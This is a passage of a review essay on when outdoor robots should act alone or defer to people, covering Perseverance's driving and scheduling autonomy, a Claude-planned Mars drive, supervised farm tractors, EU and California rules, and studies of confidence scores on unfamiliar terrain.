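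A special team reviewed the settings and raised the maximum tilt after running many randomised simulations. The rover later drove itself up slopes of more than 20°. Maimone and colleagues also describe a software update with 14 changes to driving and localisation, which the rover began using in August 2025. The full-scale test rover on Earth had lost some of its wheel motors to another experiment, so the engineers couldn't test all the changes in time. They sent the update with the untested features switched off. Explicit settings make this easy, because an engineer can turn one feature off without touching the rest.

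A tilt limit works less well on sand. At Midtoya, the wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20°, so 100 m of wheel turning moved the rover less than 6 m. The science team gave up on reaching the bedrock there, though the rover had climbed equally steep slopes on firmer ground. A slip limit can be used to distinguish sand from firmer ground, but only after the wheels have begun to slip. The height map also doesn't show what is under the surface. In 2023 the steering motors stalled against firmly buried rocks that Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs because only a small part was showing.

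*Learning to Drive on Mars* therefore proposes giving the rover a learned estimate of traversability in addition to the geometric check. The rover could then avoid ground that looks soft while still rejecting every path that fails the wheel check.

Planners sometimes suspend a limit because they know why it exists. On the bland ground near the top of the crater rim, where the rover kept losing track of its movement, the standard protection had ended two drives. For the third, the planners switched it off and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward, and the ground there had proved firm. A fixed rule could not have made this exception, which depended on knowledge of both the rover and the ground. After 26 m the rover reached ground with more visible features,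 and the measurements worked again.

### Routes planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images, slope data and material from their years of experience with the rover. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a route from ten-metre segments, and then criticised and revised its own work. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

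To check the result, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. One was in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed up more clearly in images from the ground. JPL says the model used the same imagery as human planners, but according to Anthropic it had not seen these images. The correction mattered because sand can end a rover's mission; Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

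The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. Its own software was still comparing paths as it drove, so a badly placed waypoint would have had to get past the simulation, the engineers and then ENav before causing any harm. These checks made the experiment fairly safe, but they also mean that two successful drives don't show how good the unchecked routes would have been. The more immediate benefit is that, by the estimate of JPL's engineers, using the model would halve the time they spend planning routes.

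### Letting the rover manage its day

Fixed plans waste time in the work a rover does besides driving. Its motors and instruments have to be warm before it can use them, and operators can't predict exactly how long the heating will take. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, explain that operators used to set a fixed time for each activity using conservative models. If they allowed 40 minutes for heating and it took 25, the rover stayed awake for the extra 15 minutes, draining its battery.

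Since 5 October 2023, a program called the On Board Planner has decided when the rover on Mars starts heating, when it sleeps to save energy, and when it runs each activity on the operators' list. The program revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever something fails or finishes early or late. If there is energy to spare, it can add activities the operators marked as optional.

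The operators still set the limits. For instance, if a long observation might delay a drive until it is too late to start, they can give the observation a cut-off time. They know what the schedule can't include, but they no longer know the exact schedule beforehand, which makes it harder to explain to the rest of the rover team.

JPL introduced the planner slowly. It ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff took a course on the planner before regular use began. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. The team had gone back to the old method only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, never because of a fault.

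An informal analysis of more than 300 of those days found that the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the work that the operators had scheduled directly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the overall gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. Chien sees more value in the rover ending its days with more energy left, because it then needs fewer days just for recharging and finishes its main work sooner.

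These gains are modest compared with those from AutoNav, but the planner is a good example of where a robot's assessment of its own state is most reliable. A rover can directly measure its battery charge and the temperature of its motors, but not the firmness of sand it hasn't reached.

### How much of this works on Earth

Mars is unfamiliar, but *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) points out that almost nothing there moves, so a rock seen in the morning is in the same place in the afternoon. On a farm, the farmer knows the ground well, but people and animals cross it, and the plants on it grow.

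Perseverance takes almost ten minutes to cover the 15 m that it checks ahead. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would cover about 800 m in that time. TerraSentia, a crop robot, covers 15 m in 25 seconds at 0.6 m/s, but it could still meet a person who was 35 m from its path when it checked. A path may become unsafe after the software approves it, so the robot has to keep checking and be able to stop quickly.

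Some limits transfer easily. Limits on tilt, wheel slip and motor current rely on measurements of the robot's own body, so they work much the same way in a muddy field as on Mars. Zones work for ponds, ditches and roads because these don't move. It would make sense to enlarge the zones when the robot's position is uncertain, for example under leaves that block satellite signals, and to shrink them again once it has a clear view of the sky.

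Plants make fixed limits harder to apply. On a height map, a clump of grass that would bend under the wheels can look like a rock, and long grass can hide a ditch. If designers keep the strict rule, the robot will stop at harmless clumps. If they make an exception for grass, the software has to recognise grass, and the limit is then only as reliable as that recognition. A rule that the robot must stop when a person comes within 10 m has the same problem. Anyone can inspect the rule, but its safety depends on a detector that may miss someone crouching between the rows, so designers still need to know whether the robot's confidence is accurate.

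A robot on Earth also can't always stop safely. Nothing will run into Perseverance while it waits for instructions, but a robot that stops on a farm track could be in the way of a tractor.

Limits also take skilled work to maintain. The team that operates the wheels, arm and drill of one robot, Perseverance, has had up to 60 engineers. A grower can draw a field's boundary once and use it for years, but someone still has to notice changes to the land, such as a flood washing away part of the bank.

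Finally, farms and Mars missions differ in how much harm a failure does compared with a stop. The robot in the earlier cornfield example should accept risks of up to about 4%, some 30 times what the example for Mars allows. Limits as strict as the rover's would make it stop far too often. Two months without autonomous driving were tolerable on a mission that has lasted more than five years, but a grower whose robot couldn't drive itself for that long could lose the harvest. But when a farm robot stops at something it can't identify, a person can often look at it within minutes.

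## The fifth view: a person decides doubtful cases, as with farm machines

In the fifth view, the machine handles ordinary ground alone and refers doubtful cases to a person. A farmer can often decide a case from one photograph when the machine can't. Suppose a driverless tractor stops in front of something pale in the stubble, and its software can't tell whether the object is a feed sack or a lamb. The farmer knows there are no sheep in that field this month, looks at the picture and sends the tractor on.

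The farmer knows much that a camera may not show, such as which corner stays wet after rain and where a drain collapsed last winter. Asking them also takes little time. If a call takes 1 minute and a failure wastes 120, the break-even rule is to call whenever the risk of failure is above about 0.8%.

The farmer also has good reason to weigh both kinds of mistake, because they lose money if the tractor flattens crops and working time if it stops needlessly. But they don't carry the responsibility alone. At a trade-fair panel in Cologne, reported by iVT International, Stefano Fiorati of the machinery maker CNH argued that manufacturers should lead discussions of liability because they understand how the system works in the field. Michael Schwall of Volvo Construction Equipment noted that liability may shift if another company converts the machine. Agni Biswas, an engineer at Danfoss, said the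 biggest challenge was finding the conditions under which a system will fail. A person on call is useful because nobody can list all those conditions in advance.

### A tractor job from start to stop

TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, by a technology lead at John Deere, describes how such a job works. It is a manufacturer's account and gives no error rates.

1. Someone positions the tractor in the field and starts the job from an app.
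2. Cameras all round the tractor film its surroundings. A neural network classifies what they show and determines, within a fraction of a second, whether the ground is safe to drive over.
3. The farmer can watch live video and job data from elsewhere and adjust settings such as speed.
4. If the software detects an obstacle, a machine fault or a problem with the quality of the work, the farmer receives a notification and can respond remotely. A tractor that has stopped for an obstacle waits until they do.

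The notification has to identify the problem as well as report that the machine has stopped. A farmer can judge a stone from a picture but can't judge an overheating gearbox that way. Fiorati argued that a driverless machine must monitor its own condition and report deterioration before it fails. Otherwise it stops in the field and nobody knows why.

The main weakness of this arrangement is in step 2, where the neural network selects the doubtful cases for the farmer to decide. If it classifies a person lying in the crop as a shadow, the tractor drives on and the farmer never receives a picture to judge.

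### How many machines one person can supervise

U.S. Sugar, a producer in Florida, has five driverless John Deere tractors preparing and cultivating its sugarcane fields day and night. According to Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026), which relies on the companies' own account, one operator at a central station will oversee several tractors at once. The company tested the technology for 18 months and expects to extend it to all its 255,000 acres (about 1,030 km²) over the next decade. Staff at the California Department of Industrial Relations describe a larger ratio for GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer, with one remote operator supervising up to ten machines through their cameras.

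The supervisor's workload is easy to calculate:

minutes of work per hour = machines × calls per machine per hour × minutes per call.

Suppose each tractor calls once per hour of work and each call takes 5 minutes, as in the earlier cornfield example. Five tractors would then take up 25 minutes of the supervisor's time each hour, ten would take up 50, and twelve would take up the whole hour.

Calls begin to queue long before that, because two machines can need help at the same time. The table uses a standard queueing model for one mechanic looking after several factory machines. It assumes that calls come at random, that their length varies around an average of 5 minutes, and that a machine stands still until the supervisor has dealt with its call.

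| Machines | Supervisor busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, all calls | Machines working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 30% | 2 min | 4.5 |
| 10 | 70% | 64% | 7 min | 8.4 |
| 15 | 91% | 88% | 17 min | 11.0 |
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 36 min | 11.9 |

The supervisor is busy a little less than the simple formula suggests, because a stopped machine makes no further calls. With five machines, the queue is a minor problem. Going from 15 machines to 20 adds less than one working machine, because almost all the extra capacity is lost to waiting for the supervisor's answer.

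Longer waits also raise the threshold at which a machine should call. In a fleet of ten, the average call takes up almost 12 minutes of the machine's time instead of 5, which raises the cornfield robot's threshold from 4.2% to nearly 10%. If only lost time counts, it is therefore reasonable for machines to take more chances when their supervisor is overloaded. The added risk may be acceptable if a tractor could only get stuck, but not if it could hit somebody.

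Shorter calls greatly reduce the supervisor's work. If the supervisor can judge each case from an image in 1 minute, ten machines create only 10 minutes of work an hour. But some problems need a visit. If the supervisor leaves for an hour to free one tractor and nobody covers, about six of the other nine machines will probably have stopped by the time the supervisor returns. False alarms at the rate CUSP's developers allowed would also cancel the time saved by shorter calls.

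The model also assumes that the supervisor notices every call immediately. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked people's eyes as they watched video from two robots and found that their patterns of attention varied. A fleet that one supervisor manages comfortably may be too much for another.

Scale also weakens the original argument for having a person decide. The farmer who recognised the feed sack knew the field, but an operator at a central station may never have walked the land in the picture. U.S. Sugar says it is retraining tractor drivers for other roles. Putting some of them at the command station would preserve part of that knowledge.

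### When the rural connection drops

A supervisor can answer a machine's calls only if they get through. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* covers an industry report by Hexagon, which makes positioning technology for driverless tractors. Hexagon warns that poor mobile coverage could restrict machines that need a constant internet connection. It calls for equipment that processes information on board and keeps operating safely when the connection fails.

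During a signal outage, a tractor with its cameras and classifier on board can keep driving on ground that its software judges safe, but it can't get help with anything else. If it normally calls for help once an hour, there is about a 28% chance that it will need help during a 20-minute outage. If it does, it will stand still until the signal returns. Meanwhile, the supervisor can't distinguish a tractor working normally from one that has stopped or hit something. A regular signal from each machine would at least show when the information on the supervisor's screen is out of date.

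Designers must decide whether the machine stops or continues during an outage. Stopping is safer where people may be nearby, but it could make the machine useless in a valley with patchy coverage. A sensible compromise would be to let the machine continue only in fields that someone has checked and found empty, and to have it wait at a spot with known coverage for the next call or check-in.

### The ARWAC ladder of autonomy

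A person can also make decisions before the machine sets off, when there is time to think and no need for a signal from the field. Moraru, Zhivkov and colleagues (2023), in *A Variable Autonomy approach for an Automated Weeding Platform*, propose this for ARWAC, a robot weighing less than 250 kg that cuts blackgrass, a weed, out of cereal crops. A drone photographs the field, software estimates how likely each spot is to contain blackgrass, and a planner works out what the robot should do. The farmer's part depends on the level of autonomy:

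- Under low-trust autonomy, the farmer writes the plan, action by action.
- Under partial-trust autonomy, the robot's software proposes a plan. The farmer can challenge it by asking why it contains one action rather than another, and then accept it or reject it.
- Under full-trust autonomy, the robot makes a plan and carries it out without anyone checking.

The farmer starts at the lowest level and stays there until they are familiar with the robot and have used it on a representative number of their fields. They move up again once they are used to its plans. The farmer decides when to take each step, based on their own confidence. In the competence-aware systems described earlier, software learns from a person's approvals which level to use.

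Moraru and colleagues want the farmer to be able to tell where the robot succeeds and where it fails. They don't define trust as a belief that the robot works well. This is a good aim, because a farmer who knows that the robot performs poorly in one awkward field can keep checking its plans there and leave it alone elsewhere.

Familiarity may not produce that knowledge. By the 95% bound used earlier, twenty fields without a serious mistake are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, or one field in seven, though such a record would reassure most people. Approving plans also doesn't show the farmer whether the robot can carry them out. Moraru and colleagues point out that a misplaced weeding tool can do far more damage than a misplaced spray, and a good plan can still end with the blade in the crop row. The ladder would be safer if each step also required a set number of fields and an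 inspection of the crop afterwards. Moraru and colleagues had not tested the ladder with users. They planned to validate the robot first, so that obvious bugs would not determine how much people trusted it.

### The EU's rules for remote supervisors

Unattended work depends on the law as well as on the farmer's trust in the machine. From 20 January 2027, most new machinery in the EU will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and includes rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

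The regulation lets the supervisor work remotely and doesn't require them to watch all the time. It also tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which favours alerts over a wall of video screens. Where the machine needs a supervisory function, that function must give the supervisor:

- a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning;
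- an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, requires them to intervene.

The word "impending" means that a machine that reports trouble only after getting stuck would not meet the requirement. The regulation doesn't require a confidence score. A separate provision covers machines whose behaviour evolves and which work at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.

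The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may do this only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working. A text message would therefore not be enough for a remote restart. The machine's control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. A farmer who recognises a feed sack can restart the machine, but if the obstacle detector still classifies the sack as a hazard, the machine will presumably stop again until somebody moves the sack.

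A lost connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The provision doesn't specify whether a brief loss of signal counts as inactivity. Supervision need not be permanent, so the supervisor may look away. But a machine without a signal can't deliver the alerts that the regulation requires, so the cautious reading is that it has to stop. That would rule out much of the offline work that Hexagon hopes for in its report.

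The regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that come under a separate EU law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built weeding robot would normally fall under the supervision rules, while a standard tractor with a driverless kit might not. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission must add relevant parts of the EU's AI law to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028.

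### California's operator rule

A California rule from the 1970s, still in force, requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Operation of Agricultural Equipment*). If the equipment follows a furrow, the operator may walk alongside instead, as long as they have a good view of its course and of any workers nearby, stay within 10 feet (3 m) of controls they can easily reach, and keep its speed to 2 mph (3.2 km/h) or less.

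The rule doesn't require the machine to send a supervisor any information, because it assumes the operator is there to see for themselves. It also fits some machines badly. The department's staff noted that GUSS has no driving position or onboard controls where an operator could stand.

Agri-Pulse reports that a memo from Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, allows driverless work in fields if no workers are in the danger zone. It remains unclear exactly what this covers. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), six robots treat vines with ultraviolet light at night on a 200-acre estate near Hopland, controlled by a person in the field. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks this is consistent with the memo, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed it.

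The state's safety standards board has rejected two petitions to change the rule, in part for lack of evidence. By 31 August 2026, it had not given formal notice of a new rule. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the board's advisory committee, says unions want data from Californian farms but the law prevents anyone from collecting it. He overstates this somewhat, because the state can grant a company an experimental exemption. But Agri-Pulse reports that only the tractor maker Monarch had gone through that process, and Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

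The committee found almost no figures on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident records don't distinguish these tractors from ordinary ones. Fleets such as U.S. Sugar's could help fill this gap if their owners published hours worked, calls, near misses and injuries. One of the four options from the board's staff would require approval of each autonomous machine before commercial use, along with prompt reports of accidents and near misses. Farm groups object that approvals would be slow, but the reporting requirement could be useful even without approvals.

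## Whether confidence scores hold on unfamiliar ground

A farmer can judge only the doubtful cases that the tractor's software sends them. The software usually picks these using a score for how uncertain it is about what its sensors show. Such scores can work reasonably well on ground similar to the training data, but researchers disagree about how well they work on new ground, where a supervisor most needs a warning.

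In new conditions, a robot may have either a poor view of something it knows, such as a ditch seen at dusk or through a muddy lens, or a clear view of something it doesn't, such as the first coil of fence wire it meets in the grass. An uncertainty score may rise in the first case but stay low in the second.

### Seven scores on three datasets

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested both kinds. A neural network classified people's activities from recordings by cameras and other sensors they wore. If the network's uncertainty was below a threshold, a robot would act on the answer unsupervised; otherwise it would defer.

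Four of the seven scores use only the probabilities the network gives to each activity. If it gives 70% to one activity, 20% to another and 10% to a third, one score is the 30% not given to the top answer, and another uses the 50-point gap between the top two. Two more scores come from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off. The last combines three separately trained networks.

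Gaus and colleagues also tested how accurate a network must be before its uncertainty is useful. They trained the network on different amounts of the data, from 5% to 70%, three times on each amount. They then looked for the lowest accuracy at which all three versions reliably assigned higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones.

| Dataset | Activities | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy needed for reliable ranking | Detection of new activities (0.5 = chance) |
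|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTEA | 20 | 46% | about 33% | 0.42 |
| EGO4D | 7 | 63.5% | about 58% | 0.35 |
| iAssist | 8 | 96.5% | about 70% | 0.49 |

The required accuracy varies so much that the designers of a terrain classifier could not rely on an existing figure and would have to repeat the test with their own data.

When accuracy was above the required level, the choice of score hardly mattered. Given one wrong and one right answer from EGO4D, each score assigned more uncertainty to the wrong one about two-thirds of the time. When Gaus and colleagues set the thresholds so that the robot acted equally often with every score, each of the other six scores led to the same decision as the reference score in at least about 98% of cases.

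### Choosing the threshold

On EGO4D, the choice of confidence threshold mattered much more than the choice between simple confidence scores. Acting only on the most confident 10% of cases cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, while swapping one simple score for another changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

An error rate of 19.9% is still one in five, and whether that is good enough depends on costs. Suppose a question costs 1 and an error costs *C*. The average cost per case is then:

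- 0.365*C* if the robot always acts;
- 1 if it always asks;
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.199*C* if it acts only on the most confident tenth.

The third policy is the best only when an error is between about 2.6 and 5 times as bad as a question. In the earlier cornfield example an error was 24 times as bad, so always asking is the best of these three policies. Gaus and colleagues applied the same reasoning, essentially the break-even rule, to the full range of thresholds. When errors were minor, the best policy was to accept every answer. When an error was 20 times as bad as deferring, the best threshold was strict and the robot deferred often.

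In one simulation, a robot had to go left, straight on or right through a narrow passage. As the robot acted alone more often, its collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. With the share of autonomous actions held at about 40%, the four main scores gave nearly the same collision rate. Collisions also rose substantially when the robot's fallback on deferring was to drive straight on instead of waiting.

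The simulation is only loosely connected to the activities. Gaus and colleagues numbered the seven activities and assigned each to one of the three manoeuvres by its remainder after dividing by three, so the first, fourth and seventh all meant "left". Mistaking one of these for another therefore counted as correct. They present the simulation as a check on the consequences of deferring and don't claim that it replaces tests on a physical robot.

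### Poor views and new activities

Gaus and colleagues removed half the frames from the recordings to imitate poor views. The confidence scores ranked errors about as well as before. The threshold chosen on clean recordings cut errors from 3.47% to 0.10% on iAssist, but it made no difference on GTEA, the least accurate of the three models, where 56% of answers were still wrong.

The large drop in errors on EGO4D, from 38.8% to 11.5%, is hard to interpret. Even on clean recordings, 19.9% of the most confident tenth of answers were wrong. The threshold was meant to let through 80% of clean cases, but it was 0.476 when the average clean score was 0.803, so the robot may have acted on far fewer cases than intended.

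To test new activities, Gaus and colleagues left out a fifth of the classes during training and checked whether the network was less certain about them. The last column of the table gives the chance that it rated a new activity as more uncertain than a known one. On EGO4D, the network was more confident about new activities than known ones, with an average confidence in its top answer of 73.8% compared with 66.3%. They suggest that the new activities shared visual and motion features with familiar ones, so the network confidently chose the nearest match. When they left out the rarest activities instead, the chance of rating a new activity as more uncertain rose to 0.67 on EGO4D.

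The same failure could easily happen outdoors, although this work involved no field robots and the recordings don't directly test performance on terrain. A classifier trained only on grass, gravel and soil has to give a mossy bog one of those labels, and may label it grass because the two can look very similar.

### Planning for poor traction with EVORA

Some off-road planners add a separate measure of how familiar the ground is. An influential example is EVORA, which Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, built around traction, the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed it commands. A robot that commands 1 m/s and moves at 0.6 m/s has a traction of 0.6. The method works as follows:

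1. A person drives the robot for a few minutes while it records its traction and the type and height of the ground.
2. A neural network learns how likely each level of traction is on each kind of ground. Two bushes may look alike although one bends and the other stops the robot, so the network predicts a range of outcomes instead of an average.
3. A second network learns how common each kind of ground was in the training data. This indicates how much evidence supports a prediction.
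4. The planner simulates possible routes using the average of the worst traction values, and adds a penalty for ground with too little evidence.

Suppose a 10 m shortcut through grass has an 80% chance of a traction of 0.9 and a 20% chance of 0.1. The average is 0.74, so a robot commanding 1 m/s would expect to cross in 13.5 seconds. A 15 m detour over firm soil, with a traction of 0.9, takes 16.7 seconds, so a planner that uses averages chooses the grass. If the planner averages only the worst 40% of outcomes, the traction on the grass falls to 0.5 and the expected time rises to 20 seconds, so it takes the detour. Averaging the worst outcomes accounts for known risks, and the penalty in step 4 covers ground the robot knows too little about.

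Cai and colleagues tested the penalty outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot, after five minutes of training. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. Without the penalty, the robot tended to get stuck, and a person had to steer it to where it could find a route. With the penalty, it needed no help and reached its goals faster.

EVORA's field trial provides evidence that a familiarity score can help, but it included only three round trips. The researchers also chose areas without short, rigid obstacles, so the trial doesn't show whether the score would detect a log hidden in grass. Before EVORA measures familiarity, another network sorts camera images into 24 types of ground and object. If that network labels the log "grass", the familiarity check may not flag it as unusual. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when the light or the season makes a place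 look too different from the training data.

### PIETRA's physical fallback

A robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain can also waste time or find no route. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the planner a simple physical model to use on such terrain. The model assumes that traction falls on steeper soil and in taller vegetation, and it calculates the robot's tilt from the height of the ground under each wheel.

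PIETRA combines the two predictions according to their evidence:

prediction = (*n*ₚ × physical prediction + *n*ₗ × learned prediction) / (*n*ₚ + *n*ₗ).

The evidence for the physical model, *n*ₚ, is a small fixed number, while the evidence from experience, *n*ₗ, depends on how familiar the ground is. If *n*ₚ is 12 and *n*ₗ is 588, the learned prediction gets 98% of the weight. On unfamiliar ground where *n*ₗ is only 3, the learned prediction gets 20% and the physical model gets 80%.

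The team trained a small car for ten minutes on flat concrete and artificial turf, then had it cross an indoor arena with fake bushes and a skateboard ramp. In 20 trials with each method, PIETRA failed once, EVORA three times and the physical model alone four times. These differences are too small to rank the methods firmly. EVORA failed because it took wide turns to avoid unfamiliar ground and left the 9.6 by 8 m arena. In an open field, the same turns might have added only a few seconds. The physical model failed because it overestimated traction on the flat floor, where PIETRA could use what it had learned in training.

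The fallback still requires the robot to recognise what is in front of it. In this test, the software treated anything green as vegetation, which was adequate for fake bushes but would also apply the vegetation rule to a green plastic drum. PIETRA therefore suits ground with an unfamiliar shape better than ground made of an unfamiliar material.

### Field results from 2025 and 2026

Later field trials show that a learned model and a geometric one can fail at the same place. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), the learned method WayFASTER wrongly classified a log as passable, and elsewhere drove the robot into rocks hidden under leaves. The geometric method classified the grass and bushes around the log as impassable, which left the robot no way through. The paper's own method got the robot past the log in two of three trials. In the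 third, a wheel hit the trunk and the robot's position estimate failed.

Designers can also use satellite images to reduce how much ground is unfamiliar to a robot. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, started with places where a vehicle had driven, then used the images to estimate the difficulty of nearby ground. This let them train a network on many plausible routes that nobody had driven. Once trained, the network uses only the view from the vehicle's camera to predict which directions lead somewhere useful.

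A field trial compared four systems on an all-terrain vehicle over five courses totalling more than 1,500 m. The vehicle needed 16 interventions without long-range predictions and 8 with an earlier method, whose overconfident predictions sometimes led it into dead ends. A version trained only on routes that people had driven needed 6, because it was underconfident and stayed on the main trail when it should have left. The full method needed 2. Broader training data clearly helped, but the trial didn't test whether the network could identify which of its remaining predictions were doubtful.

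Other recent work includes uncertainty in the penalty a planner assigns to crossing ground. *ProTrav* (2026) uses uncertainty about the ground's height. The system in *Learning to Drive on Mars* predicts a range of possible wheel slip from Perseverance's images, and its penalty is either the median prediction or the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, whichever is larger. If the median slip is 5% but the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2% and 60%, the penalty is 58%, so the planner avoids the patch even though the most likely outcome is good.

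On Martian days kept out of training, the system found 69.5% of the image points labelled hazardous, and 83.5% of its warnings were correct. A rover on Earth then used it, without retraining, to drive round large rocks. That shows some transfer to a place that looks different, but the rover's height map should detect large rocks anyway. The percentile range comes from a network that learned how much slip varies on the ground in its training data, so the range may not widen on a new kind of sand.

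### Learning from ground already crossed

A stricter rule is to trust only ground that resembles ground the robot has already crossed. De Miguel and colleagues turn each patch of a map into 32 numbers describing its colour and height, and store groups of similar patches from a drive controlled by a human operator. A new patch scores well if it is close to one of these groups. Once the operator has driven the robot onto grass, the software accepts similar grass elsewhere.

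On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises mistaken approvals most heavily, the method scored 0.72 on a university campus when the robot had driven only on paths, while two other methods scored 0.37 and 0.20. After the robot crossed the grass, the method scored 0.92 and the others 0.95 and 0.99. The other methods gained mainly because the definition of a correct answer changed in their favour, since the test counted grass as untraversable until the robot had driven on it. The method's early lead is therefore not clear evidence of an advantage when the robot has little experience. The test shows that the software follows its rule, but it does not show whether the rule prevents accidents.

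The rule's drawback showed in a simulated hilly area, where the method scored only 0.2, against more than 0.9 for the others. The robot had stayed on the path, so it rejected the slopes beside it. A simulated drive that included some steep ground raised the score to about 0.76.

A robot that keeps learning may also lose the ability to recognise unfamiliar ground. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, trained a wheeled robot at five sites in turn, from a park's asphalt trail to a dense forest. The robot used five networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign that ground was unfamiliar. The researchers then returned it to the park, where it had never driven on the grass. Three of the five comparison methods entered the grass in all three trials, and another did so in two. Only the new method and one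 that kept all the earlier data reliably avoided it. The new method trains on generated imitations of past experience and discards those it is too uncertain about.

The robot still reached its goal in 10 of the 11 trials in which it drove onto the grass, so losing the warning did little harm there. In deep mud, the same loss could have been serious.

In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026), Bricarello, Soares and colleagues had a four-legged robot predict five results of each footstep, including slip, impact and energy use. The ranges it predicted with 80% confidence contained the measured value between 71% and 85% of the time, depending on the quantity, which is fairly good calibration. But the test used surfaces that were also in the training data. When the robot later learned three new surfaces, its average error on them fell by only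 1.7%. The surfaces were artificial grass and two kinds of foam in a laboratory, and the navigation tests took place in simulation.

### CATWAY's three choices

Most of these systems either drive over the ground or avoid it. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) lets robots that take instructions through a language model execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the operator sets a penalty for each response to each type. For example, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one.

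These penalties determine the thresholds. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and *p* is the probability that it is clear, the average penalty is 20(1 − *p*) for executing it and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) for asking. Executing is best when *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing, which has a penalty of 4 if the instruction is clear, is best when *p* is below 40%. Between those values, the robot asks.

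The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, which a simple vote doesn't always provide. Suppose the language model answers "clear" ten times out of ten, but in earlier tests such unanimous votes were right only 80% of the time, and the rest of the cases were ambiguous. The threshold for choosing "clear" over "ambiguous" is 5/6, or about 83%, so the robot would never execute anything based on the vote alone. Derner found this problem in two of six model configurations. CATWAY avoids it by combining the vote with separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

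Derner calibrated the system on household instructions and then left it unchanged. Its cost was significantly lower than the alternatives' in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, but in only 9 of 18 in two new domains, a production cell and a mobile robot. Its cost was never significantly higher, and it executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. This is encouraging evidence that calibration can hold after some change of setting, but the new domains still used written instructions that fell into the same four categories. Meeting a bog for the first time is a much bigger change. An outdoor version could let the robot cross, ask its supervisor or take another route, but it would need a reliable estimate of the probability of getting stuck.

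### A field test of the warning

None of these experiments shows how often robots fail on unfamiliar ground that their software rates as safe, compared with unfamiliar ground that it rates as risky. The EVORA trial came closest, because Spot also drove without the penalty and was prone to getting stuck. But it compared whole trips, so it doesn't show how often Spot failed on the particular patches with poor scores. To find out, researchers have to send a robot slowly onto individual patches with good and poor scores, with someone ready to stop it, and record each outcome.

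Researchers could prepare three groups of crossings: familiar ground in good conditions, the same kinds of ground at dusk or with a dirty lens, and kinds of ground absent from the training data. The third group should include both harmless surfaces, such as a new type of matting, and hazards that look harmless, such as firm-looking mud. The robot would record every score before each crossing, then attempt the crossing regardless of the scores. The scores should include a simple classifier's uncertainty, a familiarity measure like EVORA's, PIETRA's combined prediction, and an alarm such as CUSP, which detected over three times as many hazards as WVN, a method based partly on novelty.

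The researchers should use familiar ground to set each confidence threshold before the test, then compare failure rates above and below it in each group. If 20% of the crossings rated risky fail and 5% of those rated safe do, about 75 crossings of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would need about 450 crossings. These should be spread over many different patches, because repeated trips across one ditch mostly show how the robot handles that ditch.

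If the scores separate failures from successes in all three groups, there is a good case for letting the robot use them to decide when to act alone, even on new ground. If they do so only on familiar ground, whether the view is clear or poor, as the results of Gaus and colleagues suggest, the robot should defer on new kinds of ground however confident it is. It would then need another way to recognise new ground, such as a map of where it has already worked or a person who knows the field.

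## Simulated tests and real outdoor conditions

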